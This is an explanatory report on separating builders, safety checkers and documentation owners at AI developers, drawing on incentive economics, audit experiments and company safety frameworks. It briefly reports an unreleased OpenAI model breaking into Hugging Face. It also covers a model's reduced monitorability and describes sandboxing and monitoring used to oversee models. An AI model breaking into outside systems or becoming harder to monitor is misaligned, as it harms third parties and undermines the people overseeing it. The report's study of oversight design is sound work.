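# Separating engineering, safety and documentation roles in AI developers

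## The three roles and what it means to separate them

AI developers are the companies and laboratories that train artificial intelligence models. They range from start-ups of five people to firms such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. At each of them, somebody has to build the model, test whether it is safe enough to use, and document the results so that customers, regulators and the public can judge for themselves. At a small company, one person may do all of this in the same week. A large company divides the work among hundreds of people and has to choose how far to separate the roles. Separation is meant to reduce the risk that people go easy on their own work, especially when their pay or standing depends on a launch. However, the people who built a model usually know most about it, so working at a distance from them can mean losing knowledge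 and time.

A *builder* is a person or team whose job is to get the model or product working and shipped. A *checker* is a person or team whose job is to find out, through tests, review or investigation, whether the model is safe enough. The *documentation owner* is the person or team responsible for the content of the published safety documents, even if someone else wrote them.

A department's name doesn't reliably show which of these roles its staff perform. For example, an engineer in a safety department who trains a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon is building a safeguard. If her manager later asks her whether the safeguard works, she is judging her own work, just as a product engineer would be, which is called *self-review*.

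It can be hard to tell which person is responsible for a document. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new AI laws, and the chapter on responsibility names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the legal entity responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited as the one responsible for compliance with the European Union's code of practice. A regulator can learn from this which company to pursue, but an employee can't learn who is responsible for a given sentence.

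### The documents

A *safety framework* is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on the idea. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that new laws increasingly include the frameworks in reporting requirements, so a policy that began as a voluntary promise can become something a company must account for. The frameworks differ a good deal. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve that then existed and found nine recurring elements.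 One was accountability, meaning some plan for people inside or outside the company to monitor whether it follows its own policy. Every framework except xAI's and Nvidia's included it.

A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. A *risk report* comes out periodically and gives the developer's argument about how much risk its models pose and why. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires a risk report every three to six months, covering all the models the company has released and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic concedes that the two documents have much in common, but a risk report must also explain whether the benefits of the models justify their risks. Testers can describe what they measured, but it is less obvious that they should write this justification, which is closer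 to an argument on behalf of the people who made the company's choices.

### One model from training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the public record of it is unusually full. Its builders were the researchers and engineers who trained it. Much of that training was reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

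OpenAI begins testing a model long before releasing it as a product. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, tests and monitors their behaviour once staff begin to use them, and adds protection against misuse when the public gains access. According to its *How we measure alignment* (2026), it checks models with fixed sets of test questions, monitoring in training and in use, and adversarial audits, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour.

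In early August, after several days of internal evaluations and advice from experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, the top level in its safety framework. It announced this in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

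OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets out who decides what to do about such a finding. Test results go into an internal document, the Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel that draws on expertise from across the company, reads it and judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report sets out the planned protections and the risk that would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision. These rules may not last, because the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

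A developer can decide to stop well before release. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's slowdown to the early evidence about Astra and to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by another of OpenAI's unreleased models. OpenAI had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

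OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI also reported that Astra's "monitorability", roughly how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from the reasoning it produces, had fallen compared with Sol's. A document owner who cared only about sales would have been tempted to leave out the decline.

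It is harder to establish who writes these papers than what they contain. In a 2023 draft of its framework, OpenAI had the Preparedness team both run the evaluations and write them up for the advisory group. (The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026, which the company disputes [Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*].) The 2025 version specifies who reads the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, but not who writes them. Anthropic states more plainly that its own subject-matter experts both assess the risks and draft the risk report. Colleagues comment on the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also decide on the model, approve it.

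Documentation is also moving earlier in development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, OpenAI argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under that plan, the person writing the documentation can delay the person building the model, which isn't possible when a report is written for launch day.

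### Degrees of separation

Two roles can be separate in one or more ways. Different people may hold them. Those people may work in different teams, or have different *reporting lines*, the chains of managers who set their tasks, pay and promotion. Their funding may come from different budgets, and they may have different employers.

Suppose a start-up hires Ravi to test the models that Dana trains. They are different people in different teams, but their reporting lines both lead to the head of product, who has promised customers a launch in March and sets both their bonuses. Now suppose Ravi leaves for an outside testing firm and the start-up hires that firm. He has a different employer, but if the head of product pays the firm's invoices and decides whether to renew its contract, the firm still depends on the person whose launch its findings could disrupt.

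Real arrangements are mixed in the same way. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is separate from the teams that train models, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and chooses whom to reappoint. The same leadership makes the decisions that the group advises on. Leadership could therefore decline to reappoint a member who objects too often, though nothing in the rules suggests that this has happened.

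Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers require more than that they work for a different employer. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest or close personal ties there. The company also says it will avoid reviewers whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. According to the company's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers since April 2026. The Trust is separate from management and elects members of the company's board.

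Sometimes a company needs to separate roles at only one point. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer runs the safety policy and also receives staff complaints about breaches of it, which is a problem if the complaint is about the officer. So the policy also lets staff complain to an executive who does not report to the officer, and if a complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, a board member must be among the recipients.

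### The three lines model

Writers on AI governance most often borrow the *three lines model*, a standard scheme that banks and other large companies use to divide up this kind of work. The first line builds the product and manages its own risk, the second sets standards and challenges the first, and the third audits both and reports to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors published the best-known version in 2013 and revised it in 2020. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors, 75 percent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, described how an AI company could apply it. As far as Schuett could tell from public information at the time, neither the big technology companies nor the medium-sized AI labs had adopted it.

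| Line | Who sits in it at an AI company | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads at a lab, or managers of individual AI products at a large company; above them the chief technology or chief scientific officer | Reports to the board on the level of risk, including risk registers, model cards and system cards |
| Second | Risk management team under a chief risk officer; legal and compliance staff who only advise | Draft policies, templates and risk taxonomies; legal opinions |
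| Third | Internal audit; possibly an ethics board, if it is independent of management | Findings to the board on shortcomings in the other two lines |

In Schuett's scheme, builders still do plenty of checking. A research lead who runs a project is also the first person responsible for its risks, and that responsibility includes testing. The second and third lines of defense add further checks by other people.

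Technical safety, ethics and policy teams have no settled place in the scheme, although most outsiders would call them an AI developer's checkers. Schuett considers putting them in the second line but on balance advises against it, observing that they rarely think of themselves as managing the company's risk. Lawyers belong to the second line if they only write opinions, and to the first if they are responsible for making the company comply. OpenAI's lawyers do more than give opinions on at least one matter, since they oversee updates to its *Frontier Governance Framework* and determine which ones it needs.

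Schuett's scheme gives documentation no line of its own and spreads it across the other lines, as the right-hand column of the table shows. A safety framework would be the sort of policy that the second line helps to draft. A system card is part of the first line's report to the board, so the builders are describing their own model. The other lines may challenge or audit that account, but nobody is specifically assigned to check that the published text matches the tests. Schuett also assumes that the reader is the board, whereas system cards are now released to the public, which tempts developers to use them as publicity.

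Critics have found fault with all three lines, and with the bureaucracy and cost of running them. Arndorfer and Minto, whose work on banks Schuett summarises, argue that the first line has often had incentives to put profit ahead of reducing risk. They add that risk staff in the second line are often too close to the people seeking profit, can adopt their attitude to risk, and often lack the skill to challenge them. Internal audit, the third line, is only as good as the individual auditors. Another critic, Zhivitskaya, noted that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it. People may also rely on somebody else to catch a problem. Schuett takes these criticisms as reasons to set the model up carefully, and thinks it would probably uncover some gaps that AI companies now miss. But he found no good study of whether the model reduces risk, and quotes a verdict that its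 effectiveness remains "untested". He treats the scandals at companies that used the model as weak evidence against it, and its popularity as weak evidence for it.

### Deciding and advising

A checker can be independent in all the ways described so far and still lack *stop authority*, the power to delay or block a training run or a launch without the builder's consent. Without that authority, the checker has at most a right to have its concerns heard.

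OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides some questions and only advises on others. It decides, for example, whether a doubtful case falls under the framework at all. If it finds that a model has reached the "High" level or above, the framework bars the model's release without sufficient safeguards. But the group only makes recommendations about the release itself. OpenAI says that leadership can decide without the group's participation and that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse leadership's decisions.

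At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on training and release, and makes the final judgement on a risk report together with the chief executive. This looks like stop authority, because the officer can withhold approval. However, the procedure has no step for resolving a disagreement between the two, so the strength of the officer's position is uncertain until one occurs. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other developers' models pose the risk anyway.

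Advice has more influence when other people can see it. Anthropic sends internal criticism of a risk report to the board and the Trust, and shows the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. OpenAI keeps a record of the advisory group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. An executive at either company can still overrule the advice, but other people could find out.

Some critics still want a veto. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2023 draft, proposed requiring four groups to sign off on a risky release and giving each a button to halt things in an emergency. It cites the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineers could advise against launching but could not forbid it. The commentary goes too far in saying that a veto would have prevented the disaster, since engineers under the same political pressure might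 not have used one. It is more cautious about companies, saying that such a scheme should work "if you mean it".

A written rule can commit the builder to stopping under set conditions before anyone has a launch date to defend. In METR's comparison, eight of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release and seven set conditions for halting development. Somebody must still judge whether a condition has been met, and if the company leaves that judgement to the builder, the builder again controls the decision to stop.

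## The case for a separate checker

A company that lets the builder decide when to stop relies on the builder to look for faults and report them. The builder may have an incentive not to do so, because finding a fault could mean losing a bonus or missing a launch date. The builder may also have a blind spot, because someone who still holds the assumption that caused a fault can miss it however hard she looks.

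Oversights and conflicts of interest need different remedies. Suppose Dana has trained a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons but has tested it only in English, because she didn't think of people asking in other languages. Paying her to be more careful won't help much, since she believes the work is done. A colleague who speaks Hindi might find the gap in an afternoon, even if he reports to the same manager. Now suppose Dana knows about the gap, but her bonus depends on launching in March. The company then needs to hear from somebody who won't lose money by reporting the gap, and it hardly matters which languages that person speaks.

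### The launch decision

Suppose a launch is worth 50 to the company, 10 to the builder and nothing to the checker, in any unit of money. If the launched model has a serious fault, the company loses 1,000. The builder or checker who approved the launch bears only 20 of that, perhaps through a lost bonus or a damaged reputation. Each party's expected gain is what it gets from the launch, minus the chance of a fault times what it would lose.

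| Chance of a fault | Company | Builder | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 − 100 = −50 | 10 − 2 = +8 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| 1% | 50 − 10 = +40 | 10 − 0.2 = +9.8 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |

The company breaks even on a launch when the chance of a fault is 5%. The builder would launch at any chance below 50%, and the checker would block at any chance above zero. So at 10% the builder launches when the company should hold, and at 1% the checker blocks a launch the company should make.

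Handing the decision to the checker can therefore make the company worse off. If nine launches in ten carry a 1% risk of a fault and the tenth carries a 10% risk, a builder who approves everything earns the company an average of 31 per launch, while a checker who blocks everything earns it nothing. If a fault also does 4,000 of harm to people outside the company, the 1% launches only break even and the 10% launch does an expected 450 of damage. Society then loses an average of 45 per launch if the builder approves everything, so blocking everything is better. The case for a veto depends heavily on how much harm falls on people who have no say in the launch.

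In principle the company could leave the decision with one person and change that person's stakes so that the ratio of gain to loss matches the company's, which is 1 to 20. A checker who gained 1 from a launch and lost 20 from a fault would break even at a 5% chance of a fault, like the company. So would a builder whose gain fell from 10 to 1. Raising her loss instead would be harder, because with a gain of 10 she would have to stand to lose 200, and most employees can't lose much more than their job. Nobody knows the real figures this precisely either, especially for a kind of fault that has never happened.

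The same payoffs also affect how hard people look for faults. Suppose a test would show for certain whether the fault is there, but nobody could fix it in time. At a 10% risk, the test is worth 45 to the company, which can launch safely nine times in ten instead of holding. The builder would have launched anyway, so the test raises her expected gain only from 8 to 9. The checker would have blocked the launch and gets nothing whether or not he runs the test, so he has no reason to run it. A company that appoints a checker with only the power to block launches may therefore get less testing than it hoped for.

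### Measured and unmeasured work

A builder's pay can also unintentionally discourage her from looking for faults. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In their example, teachers paid according to pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill what the test covers. A builder might similarly be measured on a benchmark score or a shipping date. Looking for faults is much harder to measure, because a week that turns up nothing looks the same whether she searched carefully or not at all.

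In the basic version of the model, the worker will put in a certain amount of effort for a flat salary. She finds both tasks equally tiring, so she divides her effort however the employer wants. Once the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, every hour on the unmeasured one costs her money, and she stops doing it. If the job is worthless without some attention to the unmeasured task, the best contract has no bonus. This holds even if the worker is indifferent to risk and the employer can measure the measured task perfectly.

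When the tasks compete less completely, some bonus is worth paying. Before a discount for the risk it puts on the worker, the best bonus rate is

B₁ − B₂ × d

where B₁ is the value to the employer of an extra hour on the measured task, B₂ the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one, and d the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. If an hour of building is worth 10, an hour of fault-finding is worth 8 and each hour of building displaces half an hour of fault-finding, the rate is 6. If it displaces a full hour, the rate drops to 2. An employer who wants faults found has to pay less for speed, as long as one person does both jobs.

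Splitting the job avoids this problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, with two identical workers and many small tasks, each task should be the responsibility of only one worker. They also show that whenever the two put in different amounts of effort, the easily measured tasks should go to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other. The employer can then tie the first worker's pay strongly to results without drawing effort away from the other tasks. An AI developer following this approach would give builders bonuses for shipping and pay checkers something close to a flat salary. Tying checkers' bonuses to the launch as well would bring the original problem back.

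They add that some tasks can't be separated, since a worker on piece rates may always be able to trade care for speed. Part of safety work is like this. A company can have somebody else test a finished model, but it can't so easily hand over the care that a builder takes in choosing training data, or her willingness to investigate an odd result. The evidence they cite also concerns pay and employment. For instance, electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. That supports their view that measurement shapes contracts, but their result on splitting jobs comes from a mathematical argument.

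Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, also finds that firms narrow jobs to stop workers from gaming the way they are paid, but that firms have less reason to do so when workers have moral motives of their own. Many people who build AI models care whether the models are safe. A company with such builders has less need to separate roles, though it may struggle to tell them apart from builders who only say they care.

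### Paying somebody to object

A flat salary removes the checker's reason to ignore problems, but it gives him little reason to search for them. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked whether an organisation gets more evidence from one neutral investigator or from two people who argue for opposite sides.

In their model, the organisation can stay as it is or move in one of two directions. For example, a developer that has released a model to a few customers could open it to everyone or withdraw it. Evidence may exist for each move, and searching for it takes effort that the organisation can't observe. If evidence turns up on one side only, the organisation moves that way. It stays as it is if no evidence turns up, or if evidence turns up on both sides and cancels out. The organisation can base pay on the decision but not on the evidence.

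This makes a neutral investigator expensive. Suppose each search costs 1 in effort and has a 30% chance of success, and the organisation pays a bonus whenever the evidence leads to a change. Searching one side gives the investigator a 30% chance of the bonus. Searching both gives a 42% chance of finding evidence on exactly one side, which is what earns the bonus. The second search adds only 12 percentage points because it may turn up something that cancels the first, so the bonus must be at least 8.3 to make it worthwhile. On average the organisation then pays 3.5 for work that costs 2. If each search has a 50% chance of success or better, the second search leaves the chance of a bonus unchanged or lowers it, and no bonus will persuade the investigator to search both sides.

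The organisation could instead hire two advocates and pay each only if the decision goes their way. Each has a 21% chance of winning, because their own search must succeed and the other's must fail. A bonus of about 4.8 covers the effort, so the organisation pays 2 on average for the same two searches.

A developer usually already has one of these advocates in the builder, who wants the launch, knows the model's strengths and will present them without a special bonus. The company lacks somebody who gains from making a well-supported case for holding back. *Advocates* is thus an argument for a partisan checker, although partisanship is an odd thing to want from a safety team. A later article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, *Partisan Advocates*, finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial experts, even when pay can depend on the information they provide.

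However, advocates have reason to hide what hurts their own side, and the organisation depends on the opponent to find it. That works badly if the builder controls the checker's access to the model. The theory also assumes that the decision-maker has no stake in the answer, but a chief executive who has promised investors a launch does have one.

The builder and the checker may also collude. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) modelled an owner, a supervisor and a worker, and argued that coalitions inside such a hierarchy can greatly reduce both supervision and honest communication. The supervisor learns something the worker wants to keep from the owner, and the worker rewards the supervisor for staying silent. In the launch example at a 10% risk, the builder gains 8 from launching and the checker loses 2. A favour from the builder worth between 2 and 8 to the checker would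 leave both better off and the company 50 worse off. To prevent the deal, the company would have to make an honest report worth at least 6 to the checker.

Inside a company, the favour a builder does for a checker might be a good word at promotion time or a place on the builder's next project, but it is rarely cash, and neither person need think of it as a bargain. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes an agreement to misreport what the supervisor found from a payment not to look. At an AI developer, an agreement not to look would be much harder to spot, because there would be no suppressed finding to discover later.

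### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on these incentives comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial, run with the state regulator, that covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities.

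The control group kept the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors presumably weren't taking all the measurements.

In the treatment group, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced return visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, as judged by these visits. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

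Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at control plants so that they could compare the groups. At these plants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the back-checks showed that 59% did. The false readings tended to be just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. False reports of compliance were about 80% less common at treatment plants.

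Some audit firms worked in both the treatment and control groups at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants in the treatment group. They evidently knew how to take a correct reading and did so when the terms of their work changed. If they had been unable to detect the pollution, they would have missed it in both groups.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at treatment plants than at control plants. The reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so accurate reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them.

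The trial tested the reforms as a package, so the separate effects of random assignment and central payment are unknown. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect, because reported pollution at treatment plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to control plants just as the bonus began. But the bonus started for all treatment auditors at the same time, so something else that changed that season could explain the rise. More tentative evidence suggests that auditors reported more accurately at control plants after a recent back-check. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other, since a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no back-checks, and auditors known for leniency would still win business without random assignment.

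The control group's auditors were already separate from the plants. They worked for different firms, needed recognised qualifications and could lose their licences for false reports, yet more than a quarter of their readings were false in the plant's favour. Having a separate employer did little good while the plant chose and paid the auditor. This matters for AI developers because they generally choose their own outside auditors.

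A builder can't shop around for a lenient salaried checker before each launch, and a salaried checker doesn't need to win the next contract. The pressure comes instead through managers, who decide pay, promotion and assignments. A developer could copy much of the Gujarat package by having someone outside the product team assign checkers to models, keeping checkers' pay independent of launches and asking a second group to repeat a random sample of their tests. Rewarding accuracy would be harder. An engineer can check a reading of a chimney's particle emissions by measuring again within a fortnight, but there is no comparable measurement for checking a judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its users. A developer may also have no equivalent of the regulator who can cut off a plant's electricity.

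Duflo and colleagues mention one comparison that comes closer to the case of salaried staff. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one credit rating agency and found that its internal surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams had the same employer, which suggests that separation inside a company can produce better information. The study wasn't an experiment, though, and the teams may have differed in skill or in what they knew at the time. The surveillance team's greater accuracy also didn't stop the agency from issuing the less accurate ratings.

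### Shared blind spots

None of these incentives helps if the checker is prone to the same mistakes as the builder. The classic test of this comes from software engineering. In the late 1970s, engineers began proposing N-version programming as a way to make critical systems safer. Separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently, because two of them will then rarely be wrong on the same input.

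In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

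Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not always on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. The program by the student with the most experience of this kind of software shared several faults with others, and programs from different universities also failed together.

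Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that ordinary testing may remove individual mistakes and leave the common misconceptions behind. If so, the faults that survive until a final safety review will disproportionately be ones the reviewer is also likely to miss.

If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But if one fault in ten is invisible to both, and each still misses 20% overall, then each misses about 11% of the visible faults. Together they miss about 11% of all faults, which is the invisible 10% plus about 1% from the rest. A third reviewer of the same kind barely helps, because the total can't fall below 10%. The company would do better to replace the second reviewer with someone less skilled who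 thinks differently. If that person misses 40% of faults, but independently of the first reviewer, the two together miss only 8%.

The experiment is limited as evidence about checkers because the students wrote programs and weren't asked to review each other's work. A person who would have made a mistake seems likely to overlook it in someone else's code too, but the experiment didn't test this. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers will overestimate the reliability of separate versions if they assume the versions fail independently, not that separate versions are useless. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating what it had done. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley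 Research Center, went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments can't establish independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. Interest in N-version programming has lately revived because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports. The question of shared mistakes applies to those versions, and also to an AI model checking its own work.

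For AI developers, the finding weakens any scheme that relies on the number of reviewers regardless of how they differ. A checker with her own budget and reporting line may still have trained in the same laboratory as the builder and may use the same test questions. She may also work from the same safety framework, with its fixed list of dangerous capabilities. If a danger isn't on the list, neither of them is likely to test for it. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers study how the parts of their backup systems could fail together and change the designs accordingly, rather than relying on chance to make the systems different. A developer could do something similar by choosing checkers from other fields and having them write their own tests before they see the builder's.

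A separate checker will often know less about the model than the people who built it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists conflicts of interest among the main difficulties when AI companies assess their own models, and also considers the skill and information that good evaluations require.

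## What separation costs

Separating builders from checkers can make a model less safe, as well as slower to finish. The checker may lack knowledge that the builder has, or find a fault too late to fix it easily. The builder may take less care when finding faults is somebody else's job, and the company may ignore a checker who works outside the product team. This can happen even if everyone is honest. The alternative is integration, in which the people who build a model, or colleagues on the same team, also check it.

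### Handovers and late checks

Suppose Dana removed some medical texts from a model's training data because they made it too willing to discuss poisons. Near the end of the project, a colleague put half of them back to improve the model's answers about prescriptions. Dana would test the model on poisons first. If Ravi tests it instead, with the finished model and a summary of the data, he may not know that poisons need special attention. He can ask Dana questions, but he doesn't know which ones to ask, and she may already have moved to another project.

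Better notes would help, but Dana would have to guess which of several hundred small decisions would matter to Ravi, and he would have to read about all of them.

A late check also changes which faults are worth fixing. Suppose a fault has an expected cost to the company of 20. Dana could remove it for 2 in the first month by changing the training data, but once training has finished, the only remedy is another training run, which costs 30. The company will therefore fix the fault if it learns of it in the first month but launch with it if it learns after training, even if the chief executive cares only about the company's total gains and losses. Giving Ravi the power to block the launch doesn't make the cheaper fix available again.

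A separate checker can start early, and OpenAI's proposal to document safety before each reinforcement learning run would make checks happen sooner. But early checking can waste effort, because the checker has to follow designs that the builders may abandon a week later.

### Builders who relax and checkers nobody hears

Suppose Dana's own tests catch 80% of serious faults. If Ravi then catches half of the rest, 10% get through. But Dana may test less now that Ravi is there, particularly if her manager stops giving her time for it. If she catches only 50% and Ravi still catches half of the rest, 25% get through, compared with 20% when Dana worked alone. With these figures, adding Ravi helps only if Dana still catches more than 60%. Real builders may not relax this much, but a company that counts only the faults its checker finds wouldn't notice if they did, because Ravi would have more faults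 to find and would seem to be doing better.

Checkers can also do good work that nobody acts on. Two interview studies describe this problem among staff in "responsible AI", the technology industry's name for work on fairness, privacy and similar concerns. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. The practitioners commonly complained that organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press, and that nobody was clearly accountable for the work. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* and found that they struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. The staff found their results hard to express in the metrics that managers rewarded, and frequent reorganisations cut them off from colleagues whose knowledge they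 needed.

These interviews are dated because they took place before the first safety frameworks, when companies had made fewer formal commitments about testing. The interviewees were also the people trying to raise concerns, and the people building the systems might have described the same meetings differently. Moving staff like the interviewees into product teams would probably have helped them keep their contacts. It would have done less to relieve the pressure to prioritize launches, which engineers inside product teams feel at least as strongly.

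### When one worker should do both jobs

Economists have asked whether an employer should give two successive tasks to one worker or to two. The argument closest to the case for integration comes from public building projects. Kusterer (2014), in *Incentive provision with multiple tasks and multiple agents*, describes a model by Oliver Hart in which a government can hire one firm to build and run a facility, or a separate firm for each task. The builder can spend extra on a design that makes the facility cheaper to run, but the government can't write this spending into a contract. A firm that will also run the facility has a reason to spend the extra money because it keeps the savings, while a firm that only builds gets nothing back.

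A builder who must later get her model through safety tests and deal with complaints about it has a reason to keep good records and to choose a design that is easy to test.

The result can reverse, because some investments save money by making the service worse, and a firm with both jobs has a reason to make those too. Suppose a design improvement costs 3, saves 5 in running costs and is worth 6 to users, while a shortcut costs 1, saves 4 and does users 10 of harm. The combined firm chooses both, since each saves it more than it costs. The improvement produces a net gain of 8 and the shortcut a net loss of 7, so society is better off by 1 than if separate firms did neither. If the shortcut does 12 of harm, society is worse off by 1 and separate firms are better. For a builder who also runs the safety tests, the tempting shortcut is to train the model on questions that resemble the tests,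 which helps it pass sooner without making it any safer.

Hoppe, Kusterer and Schmitz (2013) tested the model in a laboratory with 400 participants. Those who had both jobs made the useful investment and the harmful one more often than those who only built. They also produced more total value, but the researchers had chosen payoffs under which the useful investment mattered more than the harmful one. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to these incentives, but not how often combining the jobs is a good idea.

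Two further versions of the experiment tested subcontracting. Builders invested more often when they were the main contractor and had to pay someone else to run the facility than they did under separate contracts or when the operator was the main contractor. So the benefit came from making the builder pay the later costs, even though someone else did the later work. An AI developer could copy this by having a separate checker look for faults and charging the repairs to the product team's budget, but the team would then have a reason to hide faults from the checker.

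*Job design with conflicting tasks reconsidered* (Schmitz, 2012) gives a different argument for assigning conflicting tasks to one worker. In its model, workers have no savings, so the employer can't fine them for failure and has to pay bonuses for success. The less their effort raises the chance of success, the larger the bonus must be.

For example, suppose a worker will make an effort on a task only if it raises their expected pay by at least 1. On the first task, effort raises the chance of success from 20% to 60%. On the second, it raises the chance from 20% to 40% if the first task succeeded, and from 20% to 60% if the first task failed. To get full effort on both tasks, the employer must pay an average of 3.3 in total if two workers do them, but only 3.0 if one worker does both. Effort makes less difference on the second task after the first succeeds, so the employer has to offer a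 larger bonus for it. The chance to earn that larger bonus gives a single worker an extra reason to try hard at the first task.

If success on the first task instead makes effort on the second more effective, two workers are cheaper. Swapping the 40% and 60% figures for the second task raises the cost of one worker to 3.5 and lowers the cost of two to 3.2. A single worker would be tempted to slack on the first task, because failing at it leads to a larger bonus on the second.

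Building and checking a model could suit either one worker or two. A well-built model has fewer faults, so an extra hour of checking is less likely to find one, which favours a single worker. But it may also be easier to understand and test, which favours two workers.

Small changes to the assumptions also change the answer:

- In the final version of the paper, Schmitz finds that one worker is best for conflicting tasks if the first task's outcome affects the second, but two are best if the effort put into the first task affects the second directly.
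- Pi (2014) finds that two workers are best for conflicting tasks if the first outcome changes the fixed cost of the second task by a modest amount, and one is best if it changes the marginal cost.
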